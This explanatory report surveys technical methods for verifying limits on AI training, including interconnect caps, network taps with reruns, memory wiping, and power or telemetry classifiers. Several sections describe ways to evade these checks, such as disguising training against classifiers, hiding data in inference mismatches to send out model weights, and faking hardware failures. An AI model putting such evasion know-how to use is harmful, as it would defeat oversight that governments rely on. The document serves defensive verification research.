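In both training and inference, each copy of a large model runs on several chips that constantly exchange data. Training also requires communication between copies, which work through different pieces of text and combine their gradients, the adjustments to the weights, after every step. Copies used for inference answer questions independently, so a verifier could let chips communicate freely within a pod, meaning a group large enough to run one copy of the model, and restrict only the links between pods.

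Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, the model with 671 billion weights whose gradients fill about 1.34 × 10^12 bytes. A pod has to send and receive that amount at every step, or roughly every ten seconds:

training: 2 × 1.34 × 10^12 bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

Inference traffic is mostly text, which models handle as tokens (words or pieces of words). A pod of 72 chips might process up to 10,000 tokens per second on each chip, at about two bytes per token:

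inference: 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

Sarbakysh and Moskvin round these figures to 10^11 and 10^6, so training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic. Both estimates are rough, but even if each were wrong by a factor of ten, training would still need at least 1,000 times as much. With a limit of 1 MB per second, sending one set of gradients would take more than two weeks, and a large training run has many thousands of steps.

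### A test on four chips

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a small test of the idea. They used a 100-gigabit link to connect two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. They trained two small language models on the servers, then ran finished models that produced text, images and five-second videos. A program on each server counted the data passing between them.

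| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB per second |
| Low-communication training | Mostly none, with bursts of 150–200 MB per second |
| Producing images | Peaks of about 700 kB per second |
| Producing text | About 10 kB per second on average |

Video produced less traffic than images because each clip took much longer to compute. Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB per second. An alarm set at that rate detected both ordinary training and a simple form of low-communication training, and a hard cap at the same rate would have stopped the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

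The limit is only slightly above the peak traffic for images, so a busy image service might need a higher one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let an owner negotiate a higher limit by showing that its inference needs more traffic. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit. The verifier could allow rare bursts for loading, or check the weights on a server it trusts before letting them into the pod.

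The method is attractive mainly because it requires so little. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, without buying new hardware. The verifier would see only the volume and timing of the traffic, and the owner could encrypt the content. A company could also adopt the limit before any law or treaty required it.

### What a limit would miss

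In the test, the owner's software took the readings on the owner's hardware, so an owner could easily falsify them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see this version as a way to build confidence within one country and say it is not ready for real use. They report that Amodo, the hardware firm, has prototyped a version in which a separate networking processor limits the traffic from each tray of chips. That should be harder to bypass, but a limiter affects only the cables that run through it, so inspectors would still have to check that the chips had no other connections.

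The test on four chips also covered very little of what happens in a data centre. The test models fitted on one or two chips, whereas a commercial service may spread one copy of a model over dozens. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test research experiments, weather simulations or some of the techniques companies use to speed up inference. Any of these might produce enough traffic to set off false alarms.

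A more basic doubt is whether all types of training produce much more traffic than inference. The gap is largest in pretraining that changes all of a model's weights. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of producing outputs, so its traffic may look much more like that of inference. Some methods of further training, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), change only a small fraction of the weights, so the chips have less data to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a limit would prevent either. This is a serious weakness because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

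The limit also does not restrict training inside a pod. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 72 H100s would reach the draft agreement's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 13 months, but would need about 110 years to reach 10^26. An interconnect limit would therefore be much more useful for preventing very large training runs than for enforcing the draft's threshold, unless the verifier also kept the pods small or checked what happened inside them.

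### From a customer's question to a verdict

A network tap allows a closer check. On a fibre-optic cable, it can be as simple as a glass splitter that sends part of the light to a second device, which hashes the data. A detailed design for using these hashes comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from 2026. Cankaya follows one request through the system:

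1. A customer's question enters a monitored pod, and the model's answer leaves it. A tap hashes the traffic in both directions without interpreting the content.
2. The hashes go to the verifier. The owner receives the same signal through a splitter and recalculates the hashes, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The owner keeps the original data and a log that states which job each hash belongs to.
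4. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The owner feeds the matching data into a sealed facility inside the data centre, together with the model and settings it used. Computers there check that the data produce the recorded hashes.
6. The computers repeat the declared work and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also check whether the work broke the rule, for example by training a model or using an unapproved one.
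7. If the computers agree with one another, the facility releases a very short verdict to both sides.

The sealed facility would contain at least three small clusters, one each from the owner, the verifier and a third party, because neither side would trust the other's hardware. Three server racks might be enough. The chips that repeat the work would not receive the owner's recorded answer, so they could not copy it.

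If the owner can't produce the data, or the data don't match the hash, the owner has failed the check. If the repeated work gives a different answer, the owner may have made a false declaration, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the three clusters disagree, the facility releases no verdict and an investigation begins. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating, while excusing every fault would give cheats an easy defence. The two sides would have to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to investigate them.

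These reruns could catch some training that an interconnect limit would miss. If an owner used reinforcement learning to change an approved model, the model's answers should no longer match a rerun with the approved weights. However, a rerun cannot show whether somebody later uses an answer as training data for another model.

A tap on a pod's outside links records only the traffic that enters and leaves. The tap would make the results of a hidden run hard to get out of the pod, but it would not prevent the run. Cankaya would therefore also compare the amount of recorded work with the chips' capacity. The reruns help because they show how many requests the chips processed together, and so how busy the chips were.

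Cankaya designed the system to verify more than a compute cap. Governments might also agree to allow only approved models to run, or to ban certain uses, and the total FLOP used for training would reveal little about compliance with either rule. The taps would therefore record enough to identify every pass through a model. This may be more surveillance than necessary for a pause that only limits training, although the verifier would see only hashes and verdicts.

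### Recording all outside traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash the traffic and remove places where the owner could hide a message. Every network packet has a header, and some of the header's fields can hold arbitrary values. The device would overwrite these fields and send the packets on at fixed times. Both sides would contribute to the random numbers it needs, so neither could choose them.

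The paper also explains how an owner could reproduce a hash that covers more than one answer. Suppose each packet carries one token, each hash covers 150 packets, and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the owner supplies both questions and both answers, and the facility rebuilds the same 150 packets and hashes them again.

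Keeping the original data would take a lot of storage but would cost little compared with the data centre itself. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation, producing 200 million tokens per second. Services often send each token in its own message of about 200 bytes, which adds up to 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Hard drives to hold that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the site. Putting more tokens in each message and compressing the data could reduce the storage needed many times over.

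Hashes of very short messages would not protect customers' privacy, because a verifier could hash every likely message until one matched. A model typically has about 200,000 possible tokens, so a single token would be trivial to identify from its hash. Cankaya and colleagues recommend including at least ten tokens in each message, or making each hash cover many packets.

Nobody has built the complete device, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. The design depends on guards and inspectors ruling out every other route for data, including radio signals and power lines. It also cannot prevent breakdowns, which an owner might fake. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's experience training Llama 3 that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. A verifier could look for unusual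 failure rates but would have to accept some interruptions.

### What the taps would cost

Taps on outside links would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre, according to Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. The estimate starts with a pod of 256 H100s, worth about $10 million, that produces 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, including the message around it, this is less than 1 gigabit per second. A site with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. To be cautious, Cankaya allows for 100 times as much and estimates the cost of the main parts as follows:

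150 processors × $5,000 + 300 optical transceivers × $450 = $885,000

The Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis cost about $9.3 billion, so even this generous allowance is about 0.01 per cent of that. The allowance covers only materials, and installation, guards, storage and the sealed facility would cost extra. Cankaya also notes that nobody has published exactly what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre.

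Taps on links inside the data centre would cost more, roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the total, or $70 million to $525 million for the $35 billion site at New Carlisle. These taps could show which data the chips read, when somebody saved a new version of a model, and whether pods were exchanging gradients. The links between chips carry far too much data to record in full, so the verifier would have to sample them.

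Some internal links would be very hard to tap. Chips within a rack often communicate through copper cables, but glass splitters work only on optical fibre. Tapping copper would require help from the equipment's manufacturers and, by Cankaya's estimate, at least a year before production could begin. Google can join more than 9,000 of its chips in a single pod, so if taps were placed only between pods, an entire training run for a leading model could finish without its traffic passing through a tap.

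Stock exchanges provide the best precedent. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, so that regulators could later examine how people traded. Traders have strong reasons to hide manipulation, and the records have to withstand legal challenges. But an exchange controls its own building and network, whereas a verifier would install taps in a building the suspect controls.

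### How many records to check

The verifier can afford to repeat only a tiny part of a data centre's work. If it picks records at random and every rerun of a false record fails, the chance of catching at least one follows from the same kind of formula as for inspecting chips:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of records checked)

The table gives the results for different samples.

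| Records checked | If 1 per cent are false | If 0.1 per cent are false | If 0.01 per cent are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 63% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a verifier needs no more checks at a large data centre than at a small one to detect the same percentage of false records.

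Cankaya gives the example of a site with 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. Suppose the verifier reruns one request in a million, or 17,000 a day, and the owner has falsified 0.01 per cent of the records. There are then 1.7 million false records a day, and the chance that the verifier misses all of them is:

(1 − 0.000001)^1,700,000 ≈ 18 per cent

The verifier would have an 82 per cent chance of catching the owner on the first day. After a week, the owner's chance of escaping detection would be about 1 in 150,000. If each rerun took as much computing as the original request, the checking would need only a fifth of one chip's capacity. Even a rerun method that was a thousand times slower would use 0.1 per cent of the site's computing capacity.

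If 0.01 per cent of the records corresponded to the same share of the chips, the owner would have diverted 20 chips, which would need about four years to reach the Strict Threshold. Sampling could therefore be precise enough for a strict cap at a single site. But the calculation covers only work that the taps recorded, and the verifier could not find any other work even by rerunning every record.

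Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed facility. One existing system took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the records were false. Cankaya estimates that proofs for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as much computation. But these systems calculate with whole numbers, so they do not exactly reproduce the rounding of AI chips.

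### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Rounding is a problem for ordinary reruns too. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip makes billions of such additions, and their order can depend on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests it is processing together.

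A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token depends on the earlier ones. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen-3-235B was given the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, although it was set to always choose the most likely next token.

The paper's own method, also called DiFR, tolerates small differences but not large ones. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the owner and the verifier first agree on a sequence of random numbers. The verifier then feeds the question and the recorded answer into its own copy of the model and calculates which token that copy would have chosen at each point. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again, because the model can process the whole text at once. The verifier scores each mismatch by how far its copy rated a different token above the recorded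 one. If the average score is much higher than in honest runs, the answer fails.

In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly identify a model whose owner had stored each weight in only four bits to save memory. Other changes took thousands of tokens to detect. In one model, a slight increase in the randomness of the answers was hard to detect when the owner and the verifier used different types of chip.

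DiFR was developed for cloud customers who cannot tell whether a company is running the model it advertises. A treaty would be more demanding, because an owner could use the remaining mismatches to hide information in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these could carry 0.1 bits per token. For a site with 200,000 chips, that is about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1,000 GB model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the site is fully busy and the owner controls every answer, but the rate is far higher than for any other hidden channel the paper considers.

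An exact match would close that channel. In tests with standard public software, Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, under the same conditions. The verifier needs to know:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights and the precision of the numbers
- how the owner divided the model among chips
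- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together

Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the owner would have to log just one extra number for each pass through the model. Separate A100s at two cloud companies gave the same results. The only random differences came from certain routines for compressed models, which an owner could avoid.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts the exact results of several types of Nvidia chip. It reproduced a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small model with about 4 billion weights. With such a program, a verifier would not need the same chips as the owner. The program is a proof of concept, and nobody has optimised its speed. Another option is software that always adds numbers in the same order. An early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced output by about 20 per cent,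 while DeepSeek reports that its own version reduces output very little.

Most of this work concerns inference. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar method to fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further for a customer. The system it describes divides the model into blocks of layers, records the data passing between them and gives the customer hashes of that data. The customer can later choose which layers and training steps to check. A verifier could examine a declared training run in a similar way, but for a large run it would need taps on the internal links or a monitored boundary around the whole cluster.

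### Wiping memory

A hidden training run has to keep its changed weights somewhere between steps. If the verifier could regularly empty the chips' memory and let the owner reload only approved models, the run would lose its progress. An interconnect limit would help by slowing any attempt to save the weights elsewhere. At 1 MB per second, a pod could send out only 86 GB a day, about 6 per cent of the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, stored at two bytes per weight.

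Cankaya explains that a verifier can check that a machine has cleared its memory by filling that memory with incompressible random data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces and timing the replies. A machine that had kept something else would not have room for all the random data, so it would have to fetch the missing pieces from another machine. That takes about 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with about 0.1 microseconds from its own memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier can measure this difference over a data-centre network.

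Wiping also interrupts the chips' normal work. Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its solid-state drives would take hours, and treats wiping as an optional addition to network taps. Amodo is working on the method, but its first test reportedly took about 24 hours for a single rack and left more than 100,000 GB unwiped. Keeping the drives outside the monitored pods might remove much of the delay.

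### Amodo's pilot

Amodo's pilot on a rack of H200s combines network taps with DiFR. The firm also has separate projects on hashing network packets, designing taps and analysing power use. It aims to let an owner prove claims about its chips, for example that they are doing only inference, that they are running a model which has passed certain tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data.

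Amodo has asked governments and AI companies which claims matter most, because some of the tools work for only one claim. The first claim would be the most useful for a pause. Amodo's description of the pilot gives no detection rates, costs or results from attempts to cheat. The pilot uses DiFR, which accepts approximate matches, so it does not yet test exact reruns, which would leave an owner almost no room to hide data in a model's answers.

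## Detecting training from power draw and chip telemetry

A verifier can also learn something about what a chip is doing from its electricity use, without collecting any of the owner's data. The current a chip draws depends on what it is calculating, and training produces a pattern that inference usually lacks. Four studies from 2026 tried to detect training from the chip's telemetry (its reports on its own state), its power cable, or a meter for the whole building. The results are promising, but none of the studies measured a data centre that trains frontier models.

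### Why training shows in the power draw

In each training step, the chips first calculate changes to the weights, which takes a lot of power. They then exchange these changes and draw less power while they wait for data. All the chips must finish a step before any of them starts the next, so their power draw rises and falls together. The cycle usually takes about a second, and the high-power phase fills 55 to 80 per cent of it, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

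Thousands of chips pausing at once visibly change a large building's power consumption, though a single chip's pauses would not. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on reducing these swings, reports that large clusters can shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because customers' requests arrive at different times and the software keeps adding new ones and removing finished ones. The rises and falls in separate chips' power draw therefore partly cancel out.

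Training also uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, because calculating the changes to the model's weights takes about twice as much computation as running the text through the model. A chip's power draw dips briefly while it updates the weights, because it is mostly moving numbers in and out of memory.

Grid instruments have recorded the pulses at a real site. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) describes more than a year of measurements at a 100-megawatt AI training site on the network of Dominion Energy, an American electricity company. The site's power swung at about 0.4 hertz, or once every two and a half seconds, and the pattern could change completely every few days. Engineers at first mistook the pulses for a grid stability problem, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026).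 This is good evidence that the pattern reaches the grid outside a real data centre. But Dominion was monitoring its network, and did not test whether the measurements could distinguish training from other work.

### The chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips have counters that show how hard they are working. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested whether nine of these are enough to recognise training. The nine counters measure how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data going to and from the rest of the server. Reading them once a second does not noticeably slow the chip, and they contain nothing about the model, data or code.

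Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. They included consumer cards only to test whether the method worked on different hardware. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

They then built a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories based on labelled examples, and tested it on 30-second stretches of runs that were not among its examples. It classified 98.2 per cent of the stretches correctly. It correctly identified 98.9 per cent of the training but wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work as training.

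The classifier relies heavily on patterns over time. A simpler test, based on how much calculation a chip does per byte it fetches from memory, worked badly because 101 of the 286 set-ups that involved no training fell within the range typical of training.

Rahman and Tajdari had disguised almost half of the training runs. Over five rounds they tried 20 types of disguise and improved the classifier after each round. Once its examples included a particular disguise, the classifier recognised it every time. It did worse on unfamiliar disguises, and in the last round, when the evader knew exactly how the classifier worked, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. For disguised runs on several chips, accuracy was at least 99.6 per cent, which is encouraging because large training runs use many chips.

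However, the largest test used eight chips in one server, while a large run uses thousands of chips in many servers. The results also depend on genuine readings, but the owner's software collects the readings and could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need counters the owner cannot alter, a signature on every reading, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. These requirements raise the same hardware-security problems that affect other records made by chips.

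Measuring power outside the chip can help detect disguised workloads. Rahman and Tajdari compared readings from the chip's power counter and a smart plug at the wall across 49 workloads on a desktop computer. In ordinary work, the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt the chip reported. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, which showed up at the plug but not in the chip's counters.

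### A probe on the supply cable

A verifier that measures the current with its own instrument does not have to trust the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this on one Nvidia H200 that Amodo hosted for them, and reported the test in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026). They clamped a probe around the chip's supply cables and took 10 million readings a second.

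The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models in inference and three kinds of training, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not among its examples. Always guessing "training", the most common category, would have been right 55 per cent of the time. The brief dip during the weight update made training particularly easy to recognise. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent with 38,000 readings a second, so much slower instruments might be good enough.

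Gargiulo and Kulp used another 680 recordings to test four ways of disguising training. For each test, they trained the classifier on examples that included the other three disguises but not the one being tested. It recognised three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. They designed the rule for that disguise, so it may do less well against a new one. The disguises also made training 28 to 69 per cent slower.

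Besides using only one chip, the study recorded only inference in which models read prompts without writing answers, although writing answers is a large part of a chatbot's work. A later test suggests that this type of classifier may not transfer well to new recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied both to new measurements of an H200 at Amodo, with results that a verifier could not have predicted. One version flagged all the prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of it but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

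### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson's own method, published in November, needs no examples of training to set up. The verifier records the chip's current during each kind of permitted work, and a program later flags any current that looks different. The method therefore checks whether the chip is doing work the owner declared, rather than whether it is training. Scher and Thiergart suggested this approach in 2024, but Kimpson found no earlier test of it using measurements made outside the chip.

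Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the H200 ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The permitted activity was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The recordings from the test day contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time.

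These results depend on reliable recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out the idle recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice immediately. Other faults are more dangerous because they cause no false alarms. With one faulty set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during permitted work. Recordings that include some training can cause the same kind of failure.

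The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and occasionally run known training on the chip to test the alarm. In Kimpson's tests, the working monitor flagged all such training and the silent one flagged 0.17 per cent of it. A monitor that passes this test by detecting ordinary training can still miss a disguised run.

The recordings also need to cover several days. When they came from a single session, the method wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days. A commercial data centre runs many models under changing loads, so its owner would have to declare far more than three kinds of work, and the verifier would have to record them all. Nobody has tested how well the method works with that many.

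### A meter for the whole building

A meter on a building's main supply is easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip, but it measures only the total power draw. A chip can change its power draw within microseconds, but the power supplies between the chips and the meter stretch those changes to about 50 milliseconds. The meter therefore misses fine detail but can still detect the slower rise and fall in power that repeats with each training step.

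In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They had no recordings from a real site, so they generated artificial power readings from the grid study's model of training and their own model of inference. In their simulated data centre, one main workload uses 90 per cent of the AI power, and smaller training jobs use the rest.

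The pulse is hard to follow because it drifts. One overheated chip or slow link delays all the others, so the time per step can change over seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a tracking method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves:

1. The program divides a five-minute recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strong the power swings are at each frequency.
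2. It searches for a path from piece to piece that stays on strong frequencies and changes frequency only slowly.
3. It scores the best path and reports training if the score is above a threshold.

score = average strength of the swings along the path − penalty for changes in frequency

With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of recordings without a main training run would exceed it, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, even with strong drift. A simpler method that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady pulse but only 23 per cent of those with moderate drift.

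The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, or averaging over a full second, detection fell to about a third. Equipment already in data centres may therefore be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, where the standard rack readings are averages over one second. Dominion's grid instruments, by contrast, take 30 readings a second.

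Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight disguises, most of which barely affected detection. The strongest hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but a real run lasts much longer than five minutes. To judge a whole day, they compared each score with the scores of 5,000 clean recordings. If a share p of the clean recordings scored at least as high, the evidence for training is multiplied by:

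factor = 1 / (2 × √p)

An ordinary score, with p = 0.5, multiplies the evidence by about 0.7. A score that only 1 per cent of clean recordings reach multiplies it by 5. The alarm goes off when the evidence exceeds 1,000, which takes five of these rarer scores in a row. It went off three times in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, close to the intended rate of 0.1 per cent.

When runs used the strongest disguise, the test detected 44 per cent of them within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Watching for longer would add little, because for almost all the remaining runs the evidence did not build up over time. In a small experiment, the disguise increased the computation needed to train a model to the same quality by 93 per cent.

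### What the simulation leaves out

The method detects any regular pulse. Large batches of inference can produce one, and so can a chip's own power control, which caused swings at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz in measurements of an A100. The training pulse at Dominion's site was in the same range. This overlap should matter less in a large cluster, because the power controls of separate chips are not synchronised. With 10,000 chips, their combined swing would be about 100 times that of one chip, while a synchronised training pulse would be 10,000 times that of one chip.

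Some large models may also have a slower pulse than the simulation assumes. The simulation covers cycles of up to about three seconds, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated roughly ten seconds per step for DeepSeek-R1. A verifier could search for slower pulses but would have to analyse longer stretches of data.

A site's power draw may show no training pulses for innocent reasons, because operators have started to smooth sudden swings that can damage equipment and disturb the grid. At the site with 83,000 chips, smoothing completely removed the pulses and reduced performance by less than 3 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate smoothing this thorough. Where separate equipment does the smoothing, a meter on the chips' side of that equipment would still record the pulses.

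Roughly 950 H100s could reach the Strict Threshold in a month, but they would make up only about 0.1 per cent of the capacity at New Carlisle, far below any share that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. A single meter for the building is therefore much better suited to finding a run that occupies most of a site than to enforcing the MIRI draft's limit, which would require meters on smaller groups of chips.

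### False alarms over a year

An error rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but a verifier would repeat the test all year. A year has 105,120 periods of five minutes, so a site with no forbidden training would still set off:

105,120 × 0.01 ≈ 1,050 false alarms

That is almost three false alarms a day. If the verifier starts a new one-day test every day at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it can expect only about 0.4 false alarms a year, or roughly one every three years. The table does the same calculation for the other methods, assuming that the false-alarm rates from the tests would hold all year.

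| Method | False-alarm rate | False alarms in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | 3.06% of 30-second periods | 32,000 per chip |
| Comparison with declared work | One in 8.8 hours | 1,000 per chip |
| Building meter, five-minute test | 1% of periods | 1,050 per site |
| Building meter, one-day test | 0.1% of days | 0.4 per site |

In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the counters would wrongly flag about 3,060 at any moment. A verifier could raise the threshold, which would miss more training, or respond only when the counters flagged many chips at once. But the errors may not be independent. If thousands of chips run the same permitted program and it resembles training, the counters could wrongly flag them all at once. None of the studies measured how often that would happen.

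The alarm rate for the comparison with declared work is especially uncertain. Kimpson's monitor raised no alarms during half an hour of inference, but that is too short to rule out a rate of 6.3 an hour, or about 55,000 a year for each chip.

An inspector's trust in an alarm should also depend on how common cheating is. If hidden training takes place on one day in 1,000 at the average site, 100,000 days of monitoring across many sites would include 100 days with hidden training. The one-day test would detect about 87 of them, even under the strongest disguise. It would also produce about 100 false alarms on the other 99,900 days, so slightly more than half of all alarms would be false. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to an inspection, but not if it leads straight to an accusation.

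### What each method needs

The methods differ mainly in how much the owner has to let into the data centre.

| Method | What the verifier needs | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | Monitoring software on every server and readings the owner cannot alter | 8 chips |
| Current probe with a classifier | A guarded probe on each monitored chip | 1 chip |
| Current probe with recordings of declared work | The same probe, plus supervised recordings of all permitted work | 1 chip |
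| Building meter | A guarded meter on the main supply | Simulation only |

Counters would be the cheapest option to introduce, because the chips already have them, but they would also require the verifier to trust the most owner-controlled hardware and software. Probes avoid that problem but need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. A verifier might put probes on only a sample of chips, or try to cover several chips with one probe, which Kimpson did not test.

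Faster measurements can also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover AI models' design and weights, and other work that reconstructed users' text. An owner would probably accept a building meter that takes a few readings a second more readily than a probe that takes millions.

None of these methods measures the size of a training run, which is what a compute cap limits. A separate study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), found that a power meter alone puts only a weak limit on how much hidden computation a chip could have done. The MIRI draft would still allow small training runs, so an alarm could also come from legal work. To tell whether the work was legal, the verifier would need the owner's records, a rerun of the declared work or data from network taps. Kimpson compares an alarm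 to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation.

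## Access, secrecy and trust between the parties

To explain an alarm, an owner must show a rival government its records, its machines or both. A state may refuse an effective verification method if it exposes too much. Koopmanschap and Barten study verification as a technical problem, but they warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop an agreement before technical limits do. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

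### Who would have to come in

Existing rules on AI rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China all have laws or initiatives under which official bodies audit AI developers, partly through self-reporting. It concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

A rival can do only some of those checks from a distance. According to Harack and 26 co-authors, satellites and intelligence agencies can show the general features of a country's AI programme, such as its investment in chips and power, but they do not reliably show what the chips compute. The owner has to cooperate for a rival to learn that. The table compares how much access the main methods need.

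| Method | Who enters the site | What they install | How long they stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and trade records | Nobody | Nothing | – |
| Location checks | Nobody | A software update on the chips | – |
| Chip registry | Inspectors | Seals and cameras | About a week at a very large site, then return visits |
| Weight fingerprints | Inspectors | New firmware on the chips | Repeated short visits |
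| Building power meter | Technicians | A guarded meter | Long enough to install it, then occasional checks |
| Network taps and reruns | Technicians, inspectors and guards | Taps, sensors and a sealed room of computers | Permanently |
| Whole-lab inspection | Teams of foreign inspectors | Little or nothing | Permanently |

Network taps need the most elaborate security. In Cankaya's design, which records traffic and later repeats samples of the work, the verifier would continuously watch the perimeter, the cables to its devices, and everyone who enters the building, and would need to know which equipment they touch. Sensors would detect radio signals or sounds that could carry data out, but would send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would check seals and optical parts at random. Cankaya wants a system that technicians could install within weeks or months, but has not settled where the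 verifier's staff and computers would be. One option is a small outpost in or near the data centre.

A government will probably have to grant its rival the same access it demands at the rival's sites. That gives both sides a reason to ask for less access than their technical advisers would like.

### What owners want to protect

A company's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, because anyone who copies them has the finished model without paying to train it. The weights of a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 would fit on one portable drive. Training data and code are also sensitive, since they would help a competitor build a similar model. Customers' records can include medical questions, legal documents and private conversations. For armed forces and intelligence agencies, even the times when their chips are busy may be secret.

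Harack describes a trade-off between transparency and security, because information that proves a state's compliance may also make the state less safe. Exempting all military work would avoid this problem but create an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run. Harack therefore looks for methods that would work even if a treaty covered very sensitive uses of AI. A simpler recommendation is to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, which would also keep foreign inspectors away from those sites.

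### Structured transparency

Structured transparency means deciding in advance who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* applies the idea to data centres. The parties agree which facts to check, and the verifier checks them rigorously without seeing the model weights, the training and customer data, or sensitive details of the site.

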